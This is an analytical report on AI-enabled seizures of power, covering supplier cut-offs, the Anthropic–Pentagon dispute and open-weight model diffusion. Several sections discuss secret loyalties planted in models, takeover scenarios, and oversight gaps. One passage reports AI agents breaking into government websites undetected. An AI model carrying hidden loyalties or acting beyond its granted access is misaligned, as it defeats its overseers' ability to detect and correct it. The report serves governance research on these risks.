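Selective access may be more useful to someone seizing power than a complete ban, which denies the model to a president and the president's opponents alike. Suppose Washington let a friendly leader's security service use Mythos, but that country's courts, legislature and opposition parties could not use it to protect their own computers. The leader would then have exclusive access within the country to a powerful capability. Nobody has reported such a case, but the means of arranging one now exist.

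### Two cases involving Microsoft

Companies sometimes cut off a foreign government on their own initiative. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review nine days later. On 25 September its vice-chair, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The legal basis was Microsoft's contractual terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

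This came seven weeks after the newspaper report. According to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the recordings were in a Dutch data centre, but the unit apparently moved them out of the country within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The other case concerns email, not AI, and people still dispute what happened. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) denied ever suspending its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned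 official". Microsoft did not say who disconnected him. A Microsoft executive later told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026).

Whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan, the pressure came from the United States, the supplier's home state, and the Netherlands, where the court sits, could not protect the court. Either an American company carried out an American sanction in The Hague, or the sanction was so effective that Khan's own employer enforced it. A country index would have missed the court altogether because it is not a country.

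### The attack on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline, and calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. The authorities cut power to a cluster of the buildings after a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

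Amazon advised its customers to move critical work out of the region (Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*). Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could do this fairly quickly, while the others had to wait for repairs. Physical location mattered more than the law here, because Iran had no legal authority over Amazon but its drones could reach the data centers.

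### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | Basis | Speed | What the affected party could do | Unit most likely to have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | US Commerce Department, through Anthropic | Export control law | Hours | Use older or rival models | AI-leading state |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, then increasingly the White House | Company's discretion, then government pressure | Weeks to get access, hours to lose it | Negotiate or wait | Company at first, AI-leading state later |
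| Israeli intelligence unit | Microsoft | Terms of service | Seven weeks | Move the data in advance | Company |
| Court prosecutor | US president, through Microsoft or the court | Sanctions | About three months | Switch to a Swiss provider | Supply relation |
| Amazon's data centres | Iran, then the local authorities | Military force, then control of electricity | At once | Move work to other regions | Host country |

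A close look at the country that lost service, or at its neighbours, would have been the best source of warning only in the last case. In the others, an American company or the American government made the decision. An assessor who had rated the EU's courts and elections in May 2026 would have learned nothing about the order in June. The assessor could have seen Europe's exposure from a column for dependence on foreign AI, but would have had to review the American president's legal powers over AI companies to see how Europe could lose access in an evening.

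Five cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and because all five became public, they may leave out threats that worked. For example, if an American official privately warned a foreign minister that a model might become unavailable, and the minister gave in, the service would continue and only the people involved would know about the threat.

### The power to see

Microsoft said it never looked at the Israeli unit's files. It relied on its business records, which showed that the unit used AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He did not say that looking at the files was technically impossible.

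Anthropic chose to keep more data for Fable, storing customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. When the Commerce Department lifted its order, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the American government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This is a reasonable way to catch criminals, but it also means that an American company may hold a month of a foreign official's questions and has promised to tell Washington about some kinds of use. A ministry with a private copy of a model, as DSIT has, may be better protected, depending on its contract.

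In November 2026 the American government announced restrictions on the remote use of American chips through third countries, extending its reach to data centres that it neither hosts nor owns (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners in countries under an American arms embargo. The rule does not make them find out what customers do with the chips. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences.

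The cases show that suppliers and their home states can monitor foreign users, but none shows an AI company giving its home state a foreign government's conversations with a model. Those conversations would help coup plotters, who need to know which commanders will resist and what the government is planning. They could also expose a coup. A supplier that kept no records of how customers used its model could not notice that a president was using it to draw up arrest lists, just as Microsoft did not learn about the phone calls until a newspaper reported them.

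### The power to turn a system against its user

No public case shows a supplier or its home state making an AI system act against a foreign government. Tanner and colleagues describe fears of remote interference and of back doors in military AI as reasons why governments want their own systems, not as things that have happened. The American order required Anthropic to stop providing a model, and everyone affected knew about it by the next morning, whereas a secret loyalty works only if the customer keeps using the system and suspects nothing.

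Crypto AG is a precedent from outside AI. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned this Swiss company, which sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The machines appeared to work normally, but the two agencies had weakened many of them and could read the messages. Even a careful check of the supplier's nationality would have reassured buyers, because Switzerland was neutral. The agencies could not use the machines to give orders, only to obtain information, but the case shows that a foreign state can corrupt a product that governments trust with their secrets and keep this up for many years.

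If armies become heavily automated, a supplier could also contribute to a seizure of power by cutting off a country's AI. In Davidson's scenario, nine tenths of the army have to do nothing, and the supplier could switch them off at the right moment. It would still need someone inside the country to command the remaining tenth. So a supplier could not rule a country just by cutting off its government, but it could decide a struggle that local plotters had already begun.

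### What host states and customers can do in return

A host state has physical power over any data centre on its territory. Its soldiers can occupy the building, its grid operator can cut the electricity, and its police can arrest the staff. The Emirati authorities used one of these powers because of a fire, not to coerce Amazon. If a distant supplier cut off a service, a host state could threaten to hold expensive machines until the supplier restored it.

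These powers also mostly let a host state cut off AI rather than command it. Soldiers who occupy a data centre have the chips, but the operator may have deleted or encrypted the model, and may control the software that runs the machines. An imprisoned engineer might hand over passwords, but they would work only until somebody abroad changed them. The host state would gain much more if it captured a usable copy of the model's parameters, because it could then run the model for as long as the chips lasted, provided its own engineers were good enough. Many countries lack even this leverage because they have no advanced AI chips on their territory.

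Customers can change suppliers. After the June order, France announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, treats the cut-off as a warning. But moving protects a customer only against the company it leaves. If the Israeli unit did transfer its recordings to Amazon, it escaped Microsoft's terms of service but remained within reach of the American government.

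An open-weight model gives a ministry a better way to escape a foreign developer's control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's parameters once it has published them. If the ministry runs the model on its own computers, nobody can withdraw it, and the developer cannot see what the ministry asks it. The best open-weight models are also only a few months behind the best closed ones. They protect less against hidden loyalties, because a developer could plant one before publication, and outsiders who examine the parameters may not find it. The ministry still needs chips, and would depend on American export licences for new ones.

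A government that depends on AI in an emergency needs a replacement that is already running, because it may not have time to arrange one. Microsoft's executive told the British MPs that some work can continue for a while on machines disconnected from the company's cloud. Its promise to fight suspension orders in court would help less, since a case may take months. Eighteen days without Fable was tolerable for most businesses, but it is more than twice the seven days after which Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful.

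### Which unit each power favours

The home state is the best unit for assessing the power to deny service, and at present that mostly means the United States. Its government gave the order in June, and Anthropic complied despite disagreeing. A review of the United States could examine who may issue such an order, whether a court can stop it quickly, and whether it has to be public. The assessor would then need to map supply relations to find which governments would lose something they could not replace in time. Companies deserve a separate review because they can refuse service without an order, as Microsoft did. Host countries belong in the assessment wherever an enemy or the local police could reach the machines.

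How much a foreign supplier or its home state can see of a customer's AI use depends most on the individual supply arrangement. Two ministries may use the same model from the same company, but one has a private copy and its own encryption keys, while the other leaves a month of its questions on the company's servers. An assessor would need to check the contract and the reporting duties that the home state has placed on the supplier, because a grade for the company or a score for the country would not show this difference.

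The power to turn a system against its user is a reason to assess risk by company rather than by country, because the company is where someone could most easily plant a secret loyalty and where an inspector would have the best chance of preventing it. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from how developers train models, not from any known case. The country that uses the system still has the important task of deciding how much authority to give it and whether officials can take over if they have to switch it off.

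## Whether a company could seize power without its home government

If a company's staff planted a secret loyalty in a model, their home government could send police to arrest them and soldiers to occupy their data centres. If the plotters would first have to defeat that government or recruit it, an assessor can keep the state as the main unit and examine companies as part of it. If they could seize power without doing either, companies need a separate assessment, even in a well-governed country.

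### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) tries to quantify this. "Nonplus" is a username on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and Forethought carried the post in its newsletter.

The main estimate is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption excludes futures in which AI escapes human control, but not those in which AI perfectly obeys a handful of people. The 23% isn't an annual rate, so it isn't comparable to the 12% that Ward and Beger gave Burundi for a single year.

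More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. This figure is low because, as nonplus argues, officials in the company's home country can notice its growing power and intervene. The wording could also mean that the 8% covers all routes that include a company leader, but that reason fits companies acting alone.

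These numbers are largely one person's judgement. They combine gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can expose contradictions between the guesses, but it adds no evidence about the world. The author gives wide ranges and lists the questions whose answers are most likely to change the estimates.

Even someone who accepted every number would have a reason to assess companies, because an assessor who reviewed only heads of government would miss eight of the 23 points, or about a third of the risk.

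### The two largest routes

In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler needs no coup at home. If the country's AI leads the world by a wide enough margin, the ruler gains the advantages that Forethought describes for a leading AI project, such as the ability to raise an army quickly and stop rivals from catching up.

China is the obvious candidate, and since the Communist Party can direct Chinese companies, its leader would not need to make a deal with one. China might also meet the limit of 25 people without any further seizure of power, since the Politburo, the committee at the top of the party, began its current term in 2022 with 24 members. The main obstacle is that China has far less compute than the United States. A country index would give little warning if that changed, because China's score could stay the same while its models moved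 ahead. A review of AI-leading states would be much more likely to show the change.

In the other route, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The leader commands the army and can classify documents and call off investigations. The company has the model and the engineers who can make it loyal. Normally each could stop the other, the government by scrutinizing the company and the company by refusing the leader's requests, but once they cooperate, neither side wants to.

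A country ranking scores the United States, and a company index scores each developer, but neither scores a president and a developer acting together. Adding the two scores wouldn't measure that risk, because a good score for the company may be based on the assumption that the government is watching it, and a good score for the country may be based on the assumption that companies would refuse an improper request.

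Competition makes it harder for one developer to overpower everyone else, the risk that concerned Cotra, but it gives a president who wants an AI workforce loyal to the presidency more chances to find a partner. As an invented example, suppose that three leading companies each have an independent 10% chance of agreeing to build one. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if there were only one company. An average grade for the three companies would not show this, since the president needs only the most willing of them.

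A review of the pair would examine the dealings between the president's office and the company. It would check whether they have contracts that the legislature can't read, whether the government has invested in the company, and whether the president's office has asked for changes to a model outside the normal procurement process. It would also check whether anyone else would find out about such a request. The United States has one president and three companies at the frontier, so it would need only three such reviews.

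### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

There is some evidence about whether a company would refuse, because one did in 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

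Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the later court opinion:

- In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk.
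- On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The department had other suppliers. Within about a day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks, though it said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

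Anthropic went to two courts because the department had used two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk of the kind the law covers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic disagreed and was weighing its options.

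The exclusion also applies to defence contractors' work for the department. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by Blank Rome lawyers, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. If many stop, Anthropic will lose business that the order does not cover.

The department won the main court case, but Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, losing the department as a customer. So the government was able to punish Anthropic for refusing, but the measures it used did not get it Claude on the terms it wanted. It could do without Claude partly because other companies had models of similar quality.

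The law that the department used, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product or maliciously build an unwanted function into it, which nearly describes a secret loyalty. If officials suspected that a developer had planted one in the army's AI, they could already use the law to remove it. But this dispute began over limits that Anthropic had stated openly in its contract. A president planning a self-coup could also use the law to get rid of a supplier that refused to help, and the appeals court's ruling makes it harder for such a supplier to resist.

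Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for power concentration, which seems right about the president's side of the problem. One company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, or if courts and legislators have time to act during the months it takes to replace the company.

The dispute is weaker evidence on whether a government could stop a company that was itself trying to seize power. Anthropic was a supplier arguing over a contract, and after the order it still had its models, its engineers and most of its business. Removing its products would not have stopped it from secretly using an unreleased model. The 180-day timetable, which ended on 2 September, would also be too slow for a government that discovered a secret loyalty in the middle of a coup and had only hours to remove it. The order against Fable and Mythos is better evidence of how quickly a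 government can act, because the Commerce Department got a worldwide shutdown the same evening.

### The cryptography request and the White House commitments

Later in the year the government dealt with AI companies more gently. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. A small team would do any further work in coordination with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

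In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The NSA got some of the secrecy it presumably wanted, but not the pause it had reportedly asked for. It had only made a request, so this doesn't show that the companies would have defied an order.

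This case is closer to a company seizing power than the contract dispute was. Someone who could break the encryption a government relies on might read its orders to the army, or forge them. Two private companies had found weaknesses that worried the government's own codebreakers, and they reported them, which companies plotting to seize power would not have done. The premise that a government can see a company becoming too powerful held here because the companies chose to report what they had found.

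Other events of 2026 make that premise look weaker. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. These were failures of supervision, not attempts to seize power. But if neither a company nor the government notices agents that are not trying to hide, officials may well miss a chief executive's secret project.

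Görgen's main subject is a document signed at a White House lunch on 29 September. About twenty executives and investors attended, among them Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The signatories made a "morally binding" commitment, and President Trump signed it as well. It encourages companies to:

- put internal controls on the training of models
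- appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions
- hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee

Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

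Görgen regards this as a victory for the companies, which won presidential approval to police themselves. That is fair on the terms he describes, although the president gave up no power he had seemed eager to use. The government kept its power to order a model's withdrawal or exclude a supplier, and Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle regulatory matters.

The arrangement has a serious weakness if a president and a company work together. An auditor who found signs of a secret loyalty would tell the board, which would have no duty under the commitment to tell Congress or a court. At Meta, the audit would go to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. Anthropic's board is somewhat more independent of its founders. At either company, the audit would help little if the board already supported the plan.

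### Dependence in both directions

The government looks stronger in the contract dispute and the companies look strong in the September commitments, possibly because each side needs the other. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) calls the American arrangement "mutual capture", in which the state needs a few private firms to keep its technological advantage, and the firms need the state's subsidies, protection and support abroad. The firms also influence the rules that govern them, while officials often lack the expertise to regulate systems they neither build nor run.

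On this view, a company wouldn't try to defeat its government, because it would lose its protector, and the government wouldn't use its full powers against the company, because it would damage its own advantage. Asking whether the company could win is therefore a mistake. An assessor who scored the state as if it controlled the companies, or the companies as if they were independent, would misjudge both.

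The Department of War was nevertheless willing to lose Anthropic. This is consistent with Fortunato's argument if the government depends on the leading companies as a group but can do without any one of them while the others have equally good models. Anthropic received an exclusion order when it refused alone, while the twenty executives who attended the lunch secured a commitment with no penalties. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint body to set standards for frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. If they bargain together, the government will find it harder to replace whichever one resists. The outcome of the lunch may have a simpler explanation, however, which is that the administration wanted light regulation and the companies needed no leverage to get it.

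The dependence could grow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that replace workers with AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and then to grow richer from the resulting policies. They also consider states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. A government today can survive the loss of almost any company, but a government that relied on three AI companies for most of its budget would hesitate to shut one of them down.

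A small group could seize power covertly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes an America where elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the best material benefits. In her scenario, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes and shapes what people believe. This would be especially hard for a country index to detect, because the elections it measures might go on as usual.

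Fortunato points out that the arrangement depends on frontier AI staying in a few hands. If models become cheap and widespread, the state can buy them anywhere, and the companies lose what makes them valuable as partners. The government would then have more power over each company, but any plotter with enough money for a good open-weight model and the chips to run it would also become more powerful.

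### A lead that grows too fast

A more radical objection is that one company could get so far ahead that its government could no longer stop it. In Cotra's version, AI speeds up AI research until a lead of months becomes decisive. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a common expectation that, within about a decade, the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than people. Companies are still small compared with states, and according to the same article, none earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

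Some testimony suggests that the acceleration has begun. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. rahulxyz urges readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, because they have kept releasing stronger models while calling for restraint. Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see his company's technology, but he offered the acceleration as a reason to slow down, which makes a promotional motive less likely.

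If AI research sped up, legal remedies would lag much further behind it. Seven months passed between Anthropic's refusal in February and the appeals court's ruling in September. If AI progress were ten times faster, a case of that length would span nearly six years of progress at today's pace. The company might build several generations of successors while a court was still considering whether one model was dangerous.

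Some of the government's powers don't depend on having good AI or fast courts. Police can arrest a chief executive, and an electricity company can disconnect a data centre. The government could also order cloud companies to close the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic. Google would be harder to stop this way because it has its own chips, but its data centres still need electricity. A company would have to prevent the government from using these powers, which it could plausibly do in three ways. It could hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop it. It could make the army so dependent on its AI that arresting its leaders would leave the country defenceless. Or it could plant a secret loyalty in the AI systems that the police and soldiers use.

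The first and third ways rely on secrecy, and the second relies on being irreplaceable. A very large lead in capability would make all three easier, but the third might not need one, because the government only has to install the company's model and fail to find its hidden loyalty. This is a reason to doubt that the 8% for company leaders is low merely because governments are strong. A government's strength is of little use against a loyalty that nobody has noticed in a model its own forces are using.

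### What would tell the views apart

The events of 2026 don't settle the matter, because the government had substitutes for Claude and no company was trying to take over. The table lists two future observations that would be more informative.

| What to watch | Government has the upper hand | Mutual capture | A fast lead has removed the government's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government gives a costly order to a company that it can't replace | It enforces the order and accepts the loss | It grants exceptions or quietly drops the order | The company refuses, and attempts at enforcement fail |
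| Officials learn of a dangerous new ability | Their own testers find it | The company reports it and bargains over what to do | They find out after the company has used it |

The first row would probably provide the clearest evidence. An assessor could look for it in the terms of exclusion orders, since a department that repeatedly extends a deadline for one supplier probably can't do without that supplier. The second row is easier to check early. For each new model, an assessor could record when staff first used it internally, when the government first tested it, and whether the testers found any important ability the company had not mentioned. The cryptography case seems to belong in the middle column for now.

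Neither observation would give much warning if a company pulled ahead quickly. A government could get some warning by running an exercise in which one team attacks a copy of the government's networks with a company's best unreleased model, while another team defends them with a competitor's best model. If the defenders usually win, the company's lead is not yet decisive in cyberattack, though it might be in something else. If the defenders begin to lose soon after each new model arrives, the government can no longer count on one company's AI to protect it from another's.

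Until such evidence is available, an assessor should give each leading company its own review, because the government might not notice a secret plot there. The assessor should also separately review the company's dealings with the president. This second review is more urgent if nonplus is even roughly right about where most of the risk lies. It is also harder to arrange in the United States, because most of the officials who can demand the documents work for the president.

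## Whether a seizure needs the most advanced AI

A president who worked with a leading American company would have some of the best AI in the world. A president or colonel in a poorer country would usually have only older or cheaper AI. If a power seizure isn't possible with weaker AI, assessors need to look at only a short list of states and companies. If it is possible, at least where courts and legislatures are weak, they have to look at every country.

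### Why developing countries might come first

Some writers on AI risk expect AI-enabled coups to happen first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. They argue that a government that runs its economy and army on American or Chinese models can't correct what those models do, and that after a few years it may be unable to manage without them.

Foreigners may also get less protection. A developer has to obey its own country's laws and may design its safeguards with that country's citizens in mind, so a model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one elsewhere. The limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended against the Department of War protected only Americans, which is some evidence for this. But some safeguards do extend to foreigners. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare applied everywhere, and Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli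 intelligence unit over its surveillance of Palestinians.

A foreign government or company could also supply a small local group with AI in return for mining rights, market access or diplomatic support. Once a method had worked in a country with few safeguards, people elsewhere could copy it, eventually in the country that built the AI. Developing countries would then provide an early warning, which an assessor watching only the United States and China would miss. The warning might not be very reliable, though, since a method that works where the president controls the judges could fail where the judges are independent.

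### Guatemala, Uganda and Zambia

The argument relies on two precedents. In the early 1950s the United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, was Guatemala's largest landowner. President Jacobo Árbenz began a land reform in 1952 that took much of the company's unused land and offered to pay the low value the company had declared for tax. United Fruit lobbied Washington for help. In June 1954 a few hundred exiles, armed by the CIA, crossed the border from Honduras. The Guatemalan army could have beaten them, but its officers feared an American invasion and refused to fight for Árbenz, who resigned.

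Guatemala is good evidence that foreign backers will help a small local group when they have something to gain. It is weaker evidence that a company could seize power abroad by itself. United Fruit needed its home government's help, and many historians think US officials cared more about communism than about the company's interests. The company's power at home was also limited, since the Justice Department sued it under antitrust law within days of Árbenz's fall. In 1953, an assessor would have learned more about the risk of a coup from Guatemala's relations with the United States than from a score for its courts.

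The other precedent is more recent. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ugandan police unit had failed to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition leader. The unit asked for help from technicians at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, who got into his group chat within two days. In Zambia, Huawei staff reportedly helped officials find bloggers who criticised the president. Huawei denied the report. The Journal found no evidence that Huawei executives in China had approved the work or that the Chinese government was involved.

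If the report is right, a supplier's local staff can help a ruler against his opponents without any decision at headquarters, so a review of the company's leadership might have missed it. But the technicians used ordinary spyware, not AI, and neither ruler was staging a coup. Uganda's president was still in office years later, while Zambia's president lost the 2021 election and left office even though he had been able to read his critics' messages.

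### A lower threshold in authoritarian states

In unpublished work for a Future of Life Institute project, Jeba Sania found that how advanced AI must be to endanger democracy depends on the type of regime. The threshold is lower in authoritarian states because power is easier to concentrate there. Sania described this finding to the CORDA index researchers, who reported it, but outsiders can't yet check the cases behind it.

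A leader who already has many loyal supporters in the state could plausibly seize power without the most advanced AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader can defy every court and legislature once loyal people or machines do 60% of the work of the army, police and civil service. An authoritarian leader whose supporters already do 50% needs AI to do another 10%, while an elected leader whose supporters do 10% needs AI to do another 50%, including jobs that are much harder to automate.

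In a complete autocracy, however, a ruler who buys AI already has unchecked control and is only making it more secure. The finding matters most for partly authoritarian governments, where the courts or an election could still remove the leader. It also applies more to leaders than to their rivals. An officer plotting against an autocrat would have to escape the autocrat's surveillance, so cheap AI could make army coups rarer and self-coups more common.

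### Where coups happen

Soldiers seized power eleven times in Africa between 2020 and 2025, which matches Yekple and Mitkov's count. There were two coups each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. In Asia, Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in 2021. None of these ten countries develops frontier AI or has much compute.

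A list of AI-leading states would therefore have included none of the countries where these coups happened. But the plotters succeeded without AI, and it isn't obvious how much it would have helped them. Where a few hundred soldiers can take the capital in a morning, better technology mainly helps the new rulers stay in power. AI might make a larger difference in countries where plotters now fail because too many people refuse to help.

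South Korea is one of these countries. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and within three hours 190 legislators had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. South Korea is a leading maker of the memory chips used in AI, but Yoon still depended on soldiers who hesitated. A chatbot could not have removed the legislators for him, but a surveillance system might have helped him identify beforehand which commanders to replace.

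### How quickly advanced AI spreads

Open-weight models are the main way advanced AI reaches people whom a developer would refuse to serve. The best of them come from China and are about three months behind the best American models on the general measure Raschka uses. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December 2026, by Raschka's calculation.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of its own estimates, including one for cyberattack and related skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same kind of skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

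| What the estimate covers | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
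| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers may train their models to do well on public tests. A plotter would also care more about skill at cyberattacks than about average ability, and AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber skills through most of 2025. Half a year is therefore a more realistic lag for this purpose than three months, though the lag is shrinking.

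Models half a year old can do serious damage. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model used them to produce working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 per attack. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A police unit that once had to ask Huawei's technicians for help could afford such an attack.

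How much the lag matters depends on what plotters need AI for. They may need it to be good enough for a particular job, such as reading a million private messages and picking out unhappy army officers. If a frontier model can do this today, anyone with enough chips will probably be able to do it within a year. Or they may need AI that is better than their opponents' AI, to break into computers those opponents are defending. Open-weight models don't provide a lead over rivals who download them too. But in a country whose ministries hardly use AI, a plotter with a six-month-old model could still be far ahead of everyone who might resist.

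### The chips that an open-weight model needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people could run it at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed parameters alone would fill eighteen of them. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a ministry would need three, which almost any government can afford.

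Replacing a bureaucracy would take far more hardware. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that three servers could do the work of 100 officials at once. Replacing 100,000 officials would then take 3,000 servers containing 24,000 chips, and none of the ten countries with recent coups is likely to have anything close to that. Martindale (2026) made a similar point in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* about the earlier Kimi K3, which was cheap to use but needed serious hardware to run on a large scale. A ruler could rent the chips abroad, but then a foreign company could switch them off.

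Smaller models reduce this obstacle. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. If the pattern has held, a good gaming computer can now run a model roughly as capable as the best ones of late 2025. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a country as safe just because it has no large data centre.

### Which countries import AI surveillance

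Surveillance is the one kind of AI useful for holding power that has already spread across the world. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted the countries known to use it, including face recognition, predictive policing and city networks of sensors and cameras. Digital Watch's *At least 75 countries use AI surveillance technology, report finds* summarises his first count, from 2019, in which 63 of the 75 countries bought from Chinese companies and 32 from American ones, with many buying from both.

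*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reported that the total had risen to 97 countries by 2022, including 52 democracies. Feldstein was most worried about 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features, and 44 of them already had the technology. The count includes every government that owns such systems, however it uses them, so Denmark and Uganda would each add one to the total even if they used their camera networks very differently.

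In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company websites and news reports for sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They found 1,636 deals involving 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals for each importing country.

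| Type of importing country | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals in total, partly because they buy more technology of every kind. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots, and found that weak democracies and autocracies bought more surveillance AI than expected, especially from China.

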